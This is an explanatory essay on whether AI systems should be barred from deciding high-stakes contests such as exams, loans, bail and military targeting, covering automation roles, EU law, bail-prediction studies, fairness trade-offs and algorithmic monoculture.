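# Should AI systems be barred from deciding high-stakes contests such as tests, loans and military targeting?

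## What it means for an AI system to decide a contest

An artificial intelligence (AI) system decides a contest when its output settles, or nearly settles, who wins and who loses. A contest is a decision that ranks or selects among parties with opposed interests, so an error about one can harm another. Universities run contests when they admit students by entrance test, banks when they choose which loan applications to grant, and armies when they choose targets.

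Some people argue that societies should commit in advance to keeping AI systems from deciding such contests, at least where losing has serious consequences. Others reply that people also mark exams, judge borrowers and pick targets badly, and that the better decision-maker should decide, whether human or machine. An exam board or a ministry that has to turn either view into a rule must first define what counts as deciding, because software enters these decisions in several ways and a rule against letting AI "decide" may cover only one of them.

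### Four roles for a system

Automation comes in degrees. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) summarises a well-known ten-level scale by Parasuraman and co-authors, which runs from complete human control to complete system control, including control of the action in the real world. Four roles are enough for drafting a rule.

| Role of the system | Entrance test | Loan | Targeting |
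|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the sole decision | Software marks the essays and offers go out by rank | Software refuses an online application | A weapon selects a target and fires |
| Produces a score that people normally follow | Examiners could change the software's mark but hardly ever do | A bank refuses nearly everyone below a certain score | Officers approve almost every target with a high threat score |
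| Recommends | An examiner reads the essay and weighs a suggested mark | A loan officer reads the file alongside a proposal | An analyst weighs a suggested target against other intelligence |
| Checks a human's work | Software points out marks that look out of line | Software points out refusals that differ from similar past cases | Software warns that a chosen target stands beside a hospital |

In a sole decision, the system's output determines the outcome and no person makes a judgement of their own, though a person may still deliver the result. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers who use AI in their jobs, describes automated underwriting systems (software that assesses the risk of taking on a customer). These systems generated approvals or denials, and workers passed them on to customers.

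Scores are harder to classify, as a German loan dispute shows. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ after the credit agency SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

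That last point mattered because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them significantly. If only the bank decides, the rule does not cover the score. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice rejected this reading. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases", and the judges concluded that producing such a score was itself a decision. Otherwise, they reasoned, the agency would not have to explain the score to OQ even though it knew how the score was produced, while the bank might have to explain it but would generally not have the information.

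The ruling depends on that finding of fact. A bank that regularly lent to people with low scores, after reading their files, would be using the score as a recommendation. So what an organisation does with a system's output determines the system's role, even if a contract or job description gives a person the final say.

A score can also change the question being decided. SCHUFA assigns a person to a group with comparable characteristics and assumes that she will behave as the group has behaved. A loan officer might instead ask, for example, why the applicant missed two payments in March. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue in a law-review essay that automated decisions often rely too much on quantifiable information, and that this alters the nature of the decision.

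Recommendations leave more to the person, at least on paper. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) lists an arrangement in which a person compares a face with a record, accepts or rejects the system's recommendation, and grants or denies entry. But a recommendation can become a score that people normally follow. In *From Tool to Agent*, some organisations expected professionals to begin from the system's output, and one worker said, "The AI recommendation becomes the starting point."

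A system that checks a person's work gives its opinion after the person has formed a view. This is often the mildest role, but small changes in workflow can make it less so. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviewed 113 papers on decisions that people make with the help of language models (the technology behind chatbots) and found 17 distinct roles for the model, including giving a second opinion. In some versions of that role, the model instead gives the first opinion and separates the straightforward cases from those that need a person's attention. If the straightforward cases then go through without anyone reading them, the model alone has decided them.

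A ban could stop at any of these points. The narrowest version forbids only sole decisions, and an organisation can avoid it by having someone approve each decision without reviewing it. Extending the ban to scores that people normally follow closes that gap. The CJEU has interpreted Article 22 in roughly this way, although the article has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that national or EU law authorises. A ban can also cover recommendations. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) proposes to forbid AI systems from making nuclear launch decisions "regardless of human oversight", and to ban or tightly constrain AI advice on nuclear strategy. A drawback of banning every role is that it would also remove the warning about the hospital.

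The EU's AI Act can regulate a system less strictly because of the role it plays in a decision. Under the text as amended in July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, a system on the Act's high-risk list can be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or improves completed human work. The exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate them.

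### How the three examples differ

An entrance test for a fixed number of places is zero-sum, so any gain for one candidate is a loss for the others. The university has little at stake in any single error because it fills its places either way.

A sound loan benefits both sides. For example, a plumber might borrow €10,000 for a van, earn more with it, and repay the bank €11,500. No other applicant loses anything unless the bank is short of money to lend. The two sides' interests clash when repayment is doubtful, because the applicant still wants the money and the bank does not want to lose it. If the bank wrongly refuses the plumber, she goes without the van and the bank misses out on €1,500 in interest. Unlike the university, the bank therefore has a reason of its own to correct wrong refusals, but that reason is weak in practice because the bank never learns whether the people it turned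 away would have repaid.

Targeting is adversarial because the other side tries to make the system fail, for example with decoys or camouflage. A system that performs well in trials may therefore do much worse against an enemy who has studied it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* lists adversarial vulnerability among the risks that stem from insufficient validation. Errors kill people, who may belong to neither side. Targeting is also not strictly zero-sum, because a strike that kills a bus full of civilians by mistake usually gains the attacker nothing.

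All three can be high-stakes decisions, in which the loser suffers a serious loss that is hard to reverse. The AI Act uses a similar idea. Its high-risk list already includes admissions, the evaluation of learning outcomes and creditworthiness. The criteria for adding new uses include how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome and whether the people affected can reasonably opt out. By that measure, the stakes vary a good deal within each example. A mistaken strike cannot be undone, while a rejected candidate may lose a year but be able to sit the test again. A refused borrower can try a second bank, but this helps her only if that bank does not buy the same score.

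### One admissions round, with numbers

In an invented case, software marks the essays of 1,000 candidates for 100 university places, and perfect marking would produce a definite top 100. The software marks 995 essays correctly but gives five weak ones marks high enough to put their writers well inside the top 100. The five candidates who should have come 96th to 100th now come 101st to 105th, and the university rejects them.

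Each of those five received the right mark. If one of them asks for a re-mark, an examiner will read her essay and confirm the mark, because the mistake is in someone else's essay. She will not normally see that essay, and its writer has no reason to complain about it, so she may never learn that she lost a place. If the software had marked her own essay too low, she could at least have pointed to the faulty mark.

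Appeals can even raise the net error rate. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* gives a hypothetical case in which most objections come from wealthy parents whose children rightly received low grades, and fallible human reviewers raise some of those grades. If the number of places is fixed at 100, each wrongly raised grade that gains one candidate a place also takes a place from another.

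The usual terms for such mistakes refer to a property that the system is meant to detect. In a false positive, the system flags someone who lacks the property, and in a false negative, it misses someone who has it. If the property is "belongs in the top 100", the round produced five false positives and five false negatives. When the number of places is fixed, each false positive creates a false negative, because an undeserved offer takes a place that somebody else deserved.

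The base rate is the share of a population that has a given property. Here 100 of the 1,000 candidates deserved a place, so the base rate is 10%. When the base rate is low, overall accuracy makes a system look better than it is. Even a program that rejected everybody would be right about 900 of the 1,000. The software correctly admitted 95 candidates and correctly rejected 895, so it was right about 990 people, or 99%. But it wrongly rejected five of the 100 who deserved a place, or 5%.

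Base rates matter even more when a system looks for something rare. Suppose the university also runs software to detect cheating, and 20 of the 1,000 candidates cheat. The software catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the 980 honest candidates, so 49 of the 67 people it flags, or 73%, are innocent. If 200 candidates cheated instead, the same software would catch 180 and wrongly flag 40 of the 800 honest ones, so only 18% of those flagged would be innocent. The same arithmetic applies to a military system that looks for a few fighters in a large town.

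When a bank's software rejects a borrower who would have repaid, the error is a false positive if the software looks for people who will default, but a false negative if it looks for people who will repay. A rule that caps "false positives" without saying what the software looks for could therefore protect the bank when the rule's drafters meant to protect the applicant.

### Three positions and five checks

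A party makes an advance commitment when it adopts a restriction before it is tempted to break it, and ensures that it would lose something by breaking it. The commitment can change how rivals act if they find it credible. It can also help people who know they are likely to decide badly in the moment, as Chris_Leong notes in *Pre-Commitment*.

People who accept everything so far still disagree about what to do. Some would bar whole classes of use, as the AI Now Institute's *Bright-Line Rules That Restrict the Most Harmful AI Uses Wholesale* proposes for all military applications. Others would allow AI systems to take part under conditions, as the AI Act does for exams and credit. A third group would let the more accurate decision-maker decide, on the view that people have a claim to better decisions but no special claim to human ones. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese endorses that view in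 The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*.

Part of the disagreement is over who bears the burden of proof. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that systems that make decisions about people by predicting their futures should be presumed illegitimate unless the developer can justify how the system avoids a set of recurring flaws. This standard is stricter than most conditional permissions, but unlike an outright bar, it allows systems whose developers can meet it.

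Five checks help to choose between these positions for a particular decision. A system can pass one check and fail another. For example, the invented marking software reached the right outcome for 99% of candidates but left five people with no practical way to challenge theirs.

1. Accuracy: whether the system makes fewer errors, or less costly ones, than the people it would replace.
2. Fairness: which people bear the errors that remain, and whether the same people bear them every time.
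3. Contestability: whether the loser can in practice learn the reasons, challenge them and have a wrong result reversed.
4. Human review: whether a person examines the output with the power to change it before it takes effect, and whether that person resists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite grounds to doubt it.
5. Arms races: whether each party adopts the system because its rivals do or may, so that all end up worse off than if none had, and whether an advance commitment would stop them.

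## Comparing the system with the people it would replace

Marking software that gets 5% of essays wrong is worse than examiners who get 2% wrong but better than those who get 10% wrong. An exam board therefore can't use the software's error rate alone to decide whether to bar it. The board also needs its examiners' error rate, which is often harder to measure.

### Setting up the comparison

Whoever runs the comparison should choose the outcome that matters before looking at any results. This choice is unusually easy for bail, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Under New York State law, the judge may consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court. The choice is harder in hiring, because an employer might care about sales, one-year retention or politeness to customers, and a system can pick people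 who do well on one of these and badly on another.

The people and the system have to judge the same cases. If examiners mark only the essays that the software found difficult, they will look worse than they are. The people tested should be those who do the job now, working at their usual speed, rather than ideal examiners with extra time.

The comparison also depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose that 170 of 1,000 defendants would miss court if released. Judges jail 250 people, including 50 of the 170, which leaves 120 missed court dates and 200 people in jail who would have come back. A program jails only 150 people, including 40 of the 170, which leaves 130 missed dates and 110 people jailed needlessly. The program produces ten more missed dates and 90 fewer needless jailings. It is better than the judges unless one missed date is worse than nine needless jailings, which is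 a value judgment that data can't settle.

If the program must jail exactly as many people as the judges do, we can compare them without deciding how to weigh missed court dates against needless jailings. Suppose it jails 250 people, including 70 of the 170 who would miss court. Missed dates then fall to 100 and needless jailings to 180. Because both errors fall, the program does better however they are weighed. Researchers on bail have relied on comparisons of this kind.

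### Bail decisions in New York

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a program to predict failure to appear in court from a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, and tested it on cases held back from training. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants the program ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed court.

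In the published version of their study, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) estimated that releasing people in order of predicted risk could cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. The working paper uses "crime" as shorthand for failure to appear in the New York data, so the 24.7% figure refers to a fall in missed court dates. The researchers also found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime. In a national dataset of 151,461 felony defendants, where "crime" also covers rearrest, the gains were smaller, with 18.8% less crime or 24.5% fewer people in jail.

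Estimates like these must deal with the selective-labels problem. Researchers can see an outcome (the "label"), such as whether a defendant returned to court, only for defendants whom a judge released. Universities, employers and banks likewise lack outcomes for the applicants they rejected. This missing data also makes it harder to measure discrimination by bail algorithms, as Arnold, Dobbie and Hull note in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2020).

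In bail, however, the gap is one-sided, because if the program would jail someone the judge released, the records show what that person did. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore began with a test that only involves jailing more people. Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. A strict judge who ranks defendants well should jail the riskiest of the people a lenient judge would release.

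When stricter judges jailed more people, they often passed over the riskiest defendants. The second most lenient fifth of judges could have drawn all the additional defendants they jailed, compared with the most lenient fifth, from the riskiest 12%, but only a third came from that group. Stricter judges jailed defendants at a rate 13 percentage points higher than the most lenient fifth, which cut crime by 18.7%. The same increase would have cut crime by 32.9% if they had jailed defendants in order of predicted risk.

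The main simulation needs a bigger assumption, because it also releases people whom judges jailed. It estimates these defendants' outcomes from those of released defendants with similar records. This works only if judges saw nothing in the courtroom that distinguished the jailed defendants from the released ones. The results held under fairly extreme assumptions about what judges might have seen, but the test with strict and lenient judges is still stronger evidence.

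The researchers also investigated why judges did badly. They trained a second program to imitate the judges' decisions, and it outperformed the judges. If judges had departed from their usual pattern because they knew something useful, the imitation should have done worse. Their departures seem to have been mostly noise, such as reactions to a defendant's appearance.

These results are hypothetical. The authors say that courts would surely use such predictions as aids, and that their figures do not describe a policy of letting algorithms decide.

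### Judges who override a risk score

A judge who sees a score could still add something the program lacks. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured how often this happens among 62 bail judges who handled 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges received risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode the recommendation in 18% of cases overall, and in 54% of cases where the algorithm recommended detention.

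The study compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so a preference for releasing more people neither helped nor hurt a judge's result. It measured the rate of misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, among the people released. On average, the judges' rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's would have been, an increase of 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than they would have by flipping a coin.

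The algorithm would have released some people whom the judges jailed, so the researchers estimated those outcomes by extrapolation. In an example with invented numbers, judges who release 80% of the defendants below a certain risk score see 14% misconduct, judges who release 90% see 16%, and judges who release 95% see 17%. Extending the line to a judge who releases everyone gives 18%, which is the algorithm's estimated misconduct rate if it releases the whole group.

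The result depends heavily on that line. When the authors instead assumed the best and then the worst possible behaviour by every jailed defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. Those bounds don't use the random assignment of judges, and several other ways of extrapolating gave results close to the original ones. Still, a court without random assignment could not repeat the study, and might learn almost nothing from its own records.

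The better judges seem to have used relevant facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. A court would have trouble letting only its better judges override the algorithm, because the estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to show which ones they are.

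The judges compared with the algorithm generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. Someone who wants to bar the algorithm because defendants deserve a careful hearing would also have to change how judges decide cases.

### A field experiment on job interviews

Random assignment avoids much of this reconstruction. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned about 70,000 job applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The jobs were entry-level customer-service roles in the Philippines (ERE, *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study*, 2025). Human recruiters then evaluated every interview and a standardised test, and decided whom to hire. The main estimates compare applications assigned directly to a person with those assigned directly to the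 AI, 53,660 in total (*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, 2026).

Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025) reproduces an abstract reporting that AI interviews raised job offers by 12%, job starts by 18% and 30-day retention by 17%. Professional recruiters had not expected these increases. The percentages cover all applicants, and those the firm rejected count as not having started the job, so no outcomes are missing. Starts and retention rose by almost the same proportion, which suggests that the extra recruits stayed about as often as everyone else.

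A comparison without random assignment could easily have been misleading. *Better Together* (2025) reports an experiment in which only about 25% of invited applicants completed a 30-to-40-minute AI interview. Applicants who finish may want the job more than most, so they are not a fair sample of everyone who applies.

Jabarian and Henkel's design only partly solves the selective-labels problem. Nobody saw how the rejected applicants would have performed, so the experiment can't show how many good candidates each kind of interview rejected. Thirty days is also a short test of a new employee. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that roughly 7% of the AI interviews had technical glitches and that recruiters needed about twice as long to review the notes.

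The AI asked the questions and people chose whom to hire, so this experiment does not show that AI systems should choose employees. In a 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel describe the agents as "information-collection technologies". This use would still be allowed under a rule against AI making the sole decision, but a ban on AI in any role would forbid it and, on this evidence, leave some applicants without a job they would otherwise have got.

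### Tests of current language models

The bail algorithms ranked people using a limited set of recorded facts. An employer or a tribunal in 2026 is more likely to consider using a language model that reads a whole file. There is less evidence for these models, because researchers have mostly tested whether they are consistent or agree with people, which is easier than finding out whether their choices turn out well.

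Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four language models on 210 CVs for 14 job roles and asked for their judgements in six ways. Numerical scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than pass-or-fail judgements did. When the models compared candidates, the order of presentation affected the result. The models' stated reasons often did not match their decisions. An employer that wants to know whether a model outperforms its recruiters therefore has to test the exact set-up it will use.

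Consistency can also mislead, because models that agree with one another may still disagree with people. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared the grades that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro and three human annotators gave to legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Agreement on comprehensiveness was 0.41 among the models and only 0.09 among the humans, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is about what chance would produce. Yet each model's grades correlated only weakly with the human consensus, between 0.16 and 0.33, and the paper warns against treating a model as a drop-in substitute. That warning is reasonable, but the humans hardly agreed with one another, which makes their consensus a poor standard and may explain some of the weak correlation.

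*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a more favourable result. On 25 questions about what is legally reasonable, the models' answers broadly tracked people's but varied far less. If a single model replaced a human tribunal, claimants' outcomes would depend much less on whether they drew a harsh or a generous member, but this would be an improvement only if the model's judgments were right.

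### Predicting an outcome and deciding what someone deserves

Wang and colleagues argue that even if a system predicts the chosen outcome better than people do, this would not justify letting it decide. They call deciding about people by predicting their futures "predictive optimization". The term covers a model that admits students on their predicted first-year grades, but not essay-marking software that imitates past examiners, because that software predicts nothing about a student's future.

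They argue that good predictions can lead to bad decisions. The decision may change the outcome, as when a higher interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default. People also can't tell from a prediction what would help. A student predicted to drop out may be struggling with her work or planning to move to another city, and tutoring is useless if she is moving.

They also argue that developers predict what they can measure instead of what they care about. Courts want to prevent crime, but the records contain arrests, which depend partly on whom the police choose to watch. A model can therefore predict arrests very well without predicting crime equally well.

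Bail is a good test of the first argument because Kleinberg and colleagues chose it with that problem in mind. They reason that the effect of jail on failure to appear is already known, and the only unknown is who would fail to appear. Wang and colleagues object that a focus on prediction crowds out other options, such as helping defendants get to court. This is a fair criticism of the bail system, but removing the program would not create those options. A judge who can only jail or release defendants faces the same limit and, on the evidence above, usually chooses less well than the program does.

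Some people who object to predictive systems also complain that the loser deserved to be judged on what she did, not on what similar people tend to do. Wang and colleagues instead argue that the systems fail by the developers' own standards of accuracy, fairness and efficiency. But considering what the loser deserved helps to show how far the bail results apply to other decisions.

In sentencing, a judge considers retribution, deterrence and remorse as well as the risk of reoffending. Kleinberg and colleagues write that it would be "foolish" to conclude that a program can improve sentences just because it predicts reoffending. Angelova and colleagues describe a similar limit to their own method, which requires a decision with a known and measurable aim. They give college admissions as an example of a decision with several aims.

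An entrance test also gives places to those who deserve them. The candidate who writes the best essay has earned her place, even if a model correctly predicts that she will drop out. This counts against replacing the test with a forecast, but not against using software to mark the essay, since a mark measures what she did. In lending, by contrast, few people think that a borrower deserves a loan she won't repay, and a human loan officer also has to predict whether she will. Bail decisions rely on prediction too. It is troubling to jail a defendant before his trial because of what he might do, but equally so whether a judge or an AI system makes the forecast.

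Wang and colleagues are more persuasive about the gap between advertised and actual accuracy. They describe a tool that the company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that the tool ranks a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. When outside researchers tested the tool in 2021, it scored 0.63. A regulator who had compared doctors with the advertised figure might have replaced them with a less accurate tool.

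Wang and colleagues' general presumption against such systems is less well supported. They checked eight systems for seven flaws and found some evidence in all 56 combinations, but much of it was partial or circumstantial, including the evidence for six of the seven flaws in the lending system Upstart. Their table also leaves out judges and loan officers, whose predictions also fail and whose criteria people also learn to game. They do accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if no available alternative would fix its flaws without causing other serious harms.

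For contests with a fixed number of places, one alternative they suggest is a lottery. A university could set a minimum standard and draw lots among the applicants who pass. If neither examiners nor software can reliably tell the 100th candidate from the 101st, the university would at least avoid claiming that it can.

### Whether accuracy should settle who decides

The legal scholar Aziz Huq rejects each possible ground for a right to a human decision in his 2020 article *A Right to a Human Decision*. Cary Coglianese summarizes the argument approvingly in The Regulatory Review. Huq argues that accuracy supports such a right only where people are more accurate than machines, and that the need for reasons doesn't support it because officials already make many serious decisions, including street stops, without giving any. He also doubts the appeal to dignity, because a hurried official who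 ranks people in public can be more humiliating than a machine. He concludes that people should have a claim to a well-calibrated machine decision that respects due process, privacy and equality.

In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) goes further and argues for a duty to automate where machines do better, and sometimes for a ban on human intervention. She wants lawmakers to compare people and machines on six points: performance, scale and access, opacity, ease of tracing failures, prospects for improvement, and liability. Her best precedent is from aviation, where aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and they are on autopilot.

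Some of her evidence doesn't meet her own standard. She supports self-driving cars by citing a figure that human error causes 94% of serious crashes, but that figure doesn't measure how many crashes the cars would cause. She also claims that evidence on COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, shows a reduction in overall racial bias. But Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which COMPAS was no more accurate or fair than people with little or no criminal-justice expertise.

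Aviation also differs from most contests in that everyone agrees on the aim and can see a collision. Huq concedes that machines may do worse at decisions involving fundamental choices of value. Even with more accurate predictions, someone has to decide how many needless jailings are acceptable to prevent one missed court date. A legislature can decide that in advance, though, and leave the prediction to a program.

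Huq's claim that there is more room to correct machine errors than human ones may be true of errors that somebody notices, but wrongful refusals mostly go unnoticed, whether people or software made them. People at least differ from one another, so a lenient judge sometimes releases someone a strict one would have jailed. The bail researchers depended on this variation. A single program with a fixed cut-off would remove it, unless its operators deliberately approved some people it would otherwise reject.

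The dignity argument depends heavily on what people prefer. eWeek reports that nearly four in five applicants who had a choice in the interview experiment picked the AI. That result supports Huq's doubts, but those applicants were choosing an interviewer, and a human recruiter still made the decision.

The case for choosing between people and an AI system by their accuracy is strong for bail, where the law sets one aim and researchers have measured how accurate judges are. It is much weaker for sentencing, or for an admissions process that also considers character and background, because "more accurate" has no agreed meaning there. Even for bail, comparing accuracy doesn't settle who bears the remaining errors.

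### Why a ban based on error rates expires

Suppose examiners wrongly reject 30 candidates in every 1,000, marking software wrongly rejects 50, and the exam board bars the software for that reason alone. If a new version two years later wrongly rejects 25, the board has no reason to keep the ban, even though the exam and the candidates haven't changed. The same argument would not have supported a ban in bail decisions, where a program built on records from 2008 to 2013 outperformed the judges in simulation.

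People will be most tempted to break an advance commitment not to use a system when the system looks better than they are. If the stated reason for the ban is that the system is worse, that reason will no longer seem to hold just when the commitment is needed. Supporters of a lasting ban therefore need a reason that would apply even to a system that made fewer errors than any person. For sentencing, that reason might be desert. Other possible reasons are the loser's ability to challenge the result and the danger of an arms race.

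Permission to use a system because of its error rate can also stop being justified. Wang and colleagues describe a bail tool built on data from 300 US jurisdictions. In some of the places that used it, the rate of violent reoffending was less than a tenth of the rate in that data, so the tool's thresholds led courts to detain too many people. In targeting, an enemy who adapts can make test results outdated even faster.

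A ban based on error rates should therefore include a plan for measuring them again. The organisation can run the software alongside its staff without acting on the results and compare the two, but it will still lack outcomes for the people its staff turned away. A court that assigns cases at random can use the differences between its judges to help estimate the missing outcomes. A bank could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repay. The comparison is easier for an exam board, which can give the same essays to several examiners and to the software.

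## Checking who bears the system's errors

An AI system can make fewer mistakes than the people it replaces and still make most of them about one group, such as older applicants. If every bank or employer a person applies to uses the same system, it can also wrongly reject that person every time. The usual statistical tests of fairness compare groups, so they can detect a bias against older applicants but not the repeated rejection of one capable person.

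### Measuring fairness between groups

The simplest test compares selection rates, the share of each group that the system accepts. Under the "four-fifths rule", US regulators may investigate a hiring process if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most selected group and the difference is statistically significant. The test is easy to run because it needs no information about how applicants would have turned out. But without that information, a gap in selection rates, such as a racial gap in loan approvals, can't show whether the system made mistakes.

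Other tests do measure mistakes. A system satisfies predictive parity if the same share of its refusals is correct in every group. It satisfies error-rate balance if it wrongly refuses the same share of capable people in each group, and wrongly accepts the same share of those who would fail.

COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending, satisfied predictive parity but had unequal error rates. Its predictions were equally reliable for Black and white defendants. However, *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) recounts that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants "high risk" twice as often as white defendants, and wrongly labelled white defendants "low risk" twice as often as Black defendants. Some researchers objected to the methods behind these figures, but a tool can easily have unequal error rates and equally reliable predictions at the same time.

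### Why the tests conflict

Suppose a college rejects applicants if its software predicts they will fail the course. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants. In group A, 50% would fail, and in group B, 20% would. In both groups, the software correctly predicts 80% of the failures, and 80% of the applicants it rejects would have failed.

In group A, the software correctly refuses 400 of the 500 people who would fail. Those 400 make up 80% of its refusals, so it wrongly refuses 100 capable people, or 20% of the group's 500 capable applicants. In group B, it correctly refuses 160 of the 200 who would fail. Those 160 also make up 80% of its refusals, so it wrongly refuses 40 capable people, or 5% of the group's 800 capable applicants. A capable applicant from group A is therefore four times as likely to be wrongly refused as one from group B.

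The same steps give a general formula. Let *b* be the share of a group that would fail, *c* the share of those people the software catches, and *v* the share of its refusals that are correct. Out of *N* applicants, the software correctly refuses *cbN*. It therefore refuses *cbN*/*v* in all and wrongly refuses *cbN*(1 − *v*)/*v*. Dividing by the (1 − *b*)*N* capable applicants gives:

wrongful refusal rate = *c* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *b*/(1 − *b*)

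When *c* and *v* are both 80%, the first two terms multiply to 0.2 for both groups. The last term is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, so the result is 20% for group A and 5% for group B.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that tools for predicting reoffending face this conflict when groups reoffend at different rates. One exception is a tool that never produces a false positive, because its wrongful refusal rate is zero in every group.

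*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for systems that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. It considers three conditions. First, scores should mean the same in each group, so that among people with a score of 30%, about 30% of each group fail. Second, people who will fail should have the same average score in both groups. Third, the same should be true of people who won't fail. A system can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or both groups fail at the same rate. Even nearly meeting all three requires nearly perfect predictions or nearly equal failure rates.

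The college could equalise the error rates by treating group B worse. If the software wrongly refused 160 capable applicants from group B instead of 40, the wrongful refusal rate would be 20% in both groups. But only half of the refusals in group B would then be correct, and another 120 capable people would lose their places, which would not help anyone in group A.

Better predictions help more. If the software refused 95% of the applicants who would fail, and 95% of its refusals were correct, it would wrongly refuse 5% of capable applicants in group A and 1.25% in group B. The ratio would still be four to one, but the gap would shrink from 15 percentage points to 3.75.

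### Choosing a standard openly

The same arithmetic applies to human examiners. If they caught 80% of the people who would fail, and were right in 80% of their refusals, they would also wrongly refuse 20% of capable applicants in group A and 5% in group B. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan say explicitly that their result applies to human decision-makers. The conflict is therefore a weak reason for a ban, since a ban would hand the decision to people who face the same conflict and whose error rates the college may never have measured.

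It is a better reason to make whoever runs the system say which standard the system meets and why. Predictive parity suits a college that wants each refusal to be equally well founded. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* suggests that error-rate balance matters more to applicants, particularly when they can affect their own outcomes. If a student in group A works hard enough to become capable, she still has a 20% chance of refusal, so she has less reason to make the effort than a student in group B.

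A rule must also specify whether to measure error rates overall or within subgroups. In an earlier version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), Chouldechova warned that balancing error rates between groups overall can leave them unbalanced among, for example, defendants with similar criminal records.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found a similar problem with selection rates. They studied 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used software from the company pymetrics. Across all employers, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule, so an auditor who merged every employer's data would have missed the problem. When the researchers examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed the rule for Black applicants, and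 those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

### When every decision-maker uses the same system

A system can pass all these tests and still reject the same capable people everywhere it is used. Suppose ten banks each wrongly refuse 20% of capable borrowers, and one capable borrower applies to all ten. If the banks decide independently, the chance that all ten refuse her is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If they all use the same system with the same cut-off, they all make the same decision about her, so the chance is 20%.

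With 1,000 capable borrowers, the ten banks make about 2,000 wrongful refusals whether or not they share a system. When the banks decide independently, about 890 borrowers are refused at least once, but practically everyone gets a loan somewhere. When the banks share a system, 200 borrowers are refused by all ten banks and the other 800 by none.

A shared system can shut out more capable borrowers than independent banks would, even if it is more accurate than people. If it wrongly refused only 2% of capable borrowers, it would make a tenth as many of these mistakes as the independent banks. But it would still shut out 20 of the 1,000 borrowers, while the independent banks would shut out almost nobody. This is a reason to stop everyone from relying on one system, but not to stop a single bank from using it.

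Independence also makes it easier for people who will default to get a loan. If each bank catches 80% of them, one who applies to all ten has an 89% chance of being approved by at least one bank. With a shared system, her chance is 20%. Independent banks might respond by raising their cut-offs, which would bring back some wrongful refusals.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) identifies Kathleen Creel and her co-authors as the leading critics of shared systems. Creel and Deborah Hellman warned of "algorithmic leviathans" in 2022. The basic worry is that an applicant rejected under one employer's foolish rule can try another employer, but if every employer applies the same rule, they will all reject her. Creel argues that the people a shared system excludes could reasonably reject it if a cheap alternative would exclude fewer people, not just different ones.

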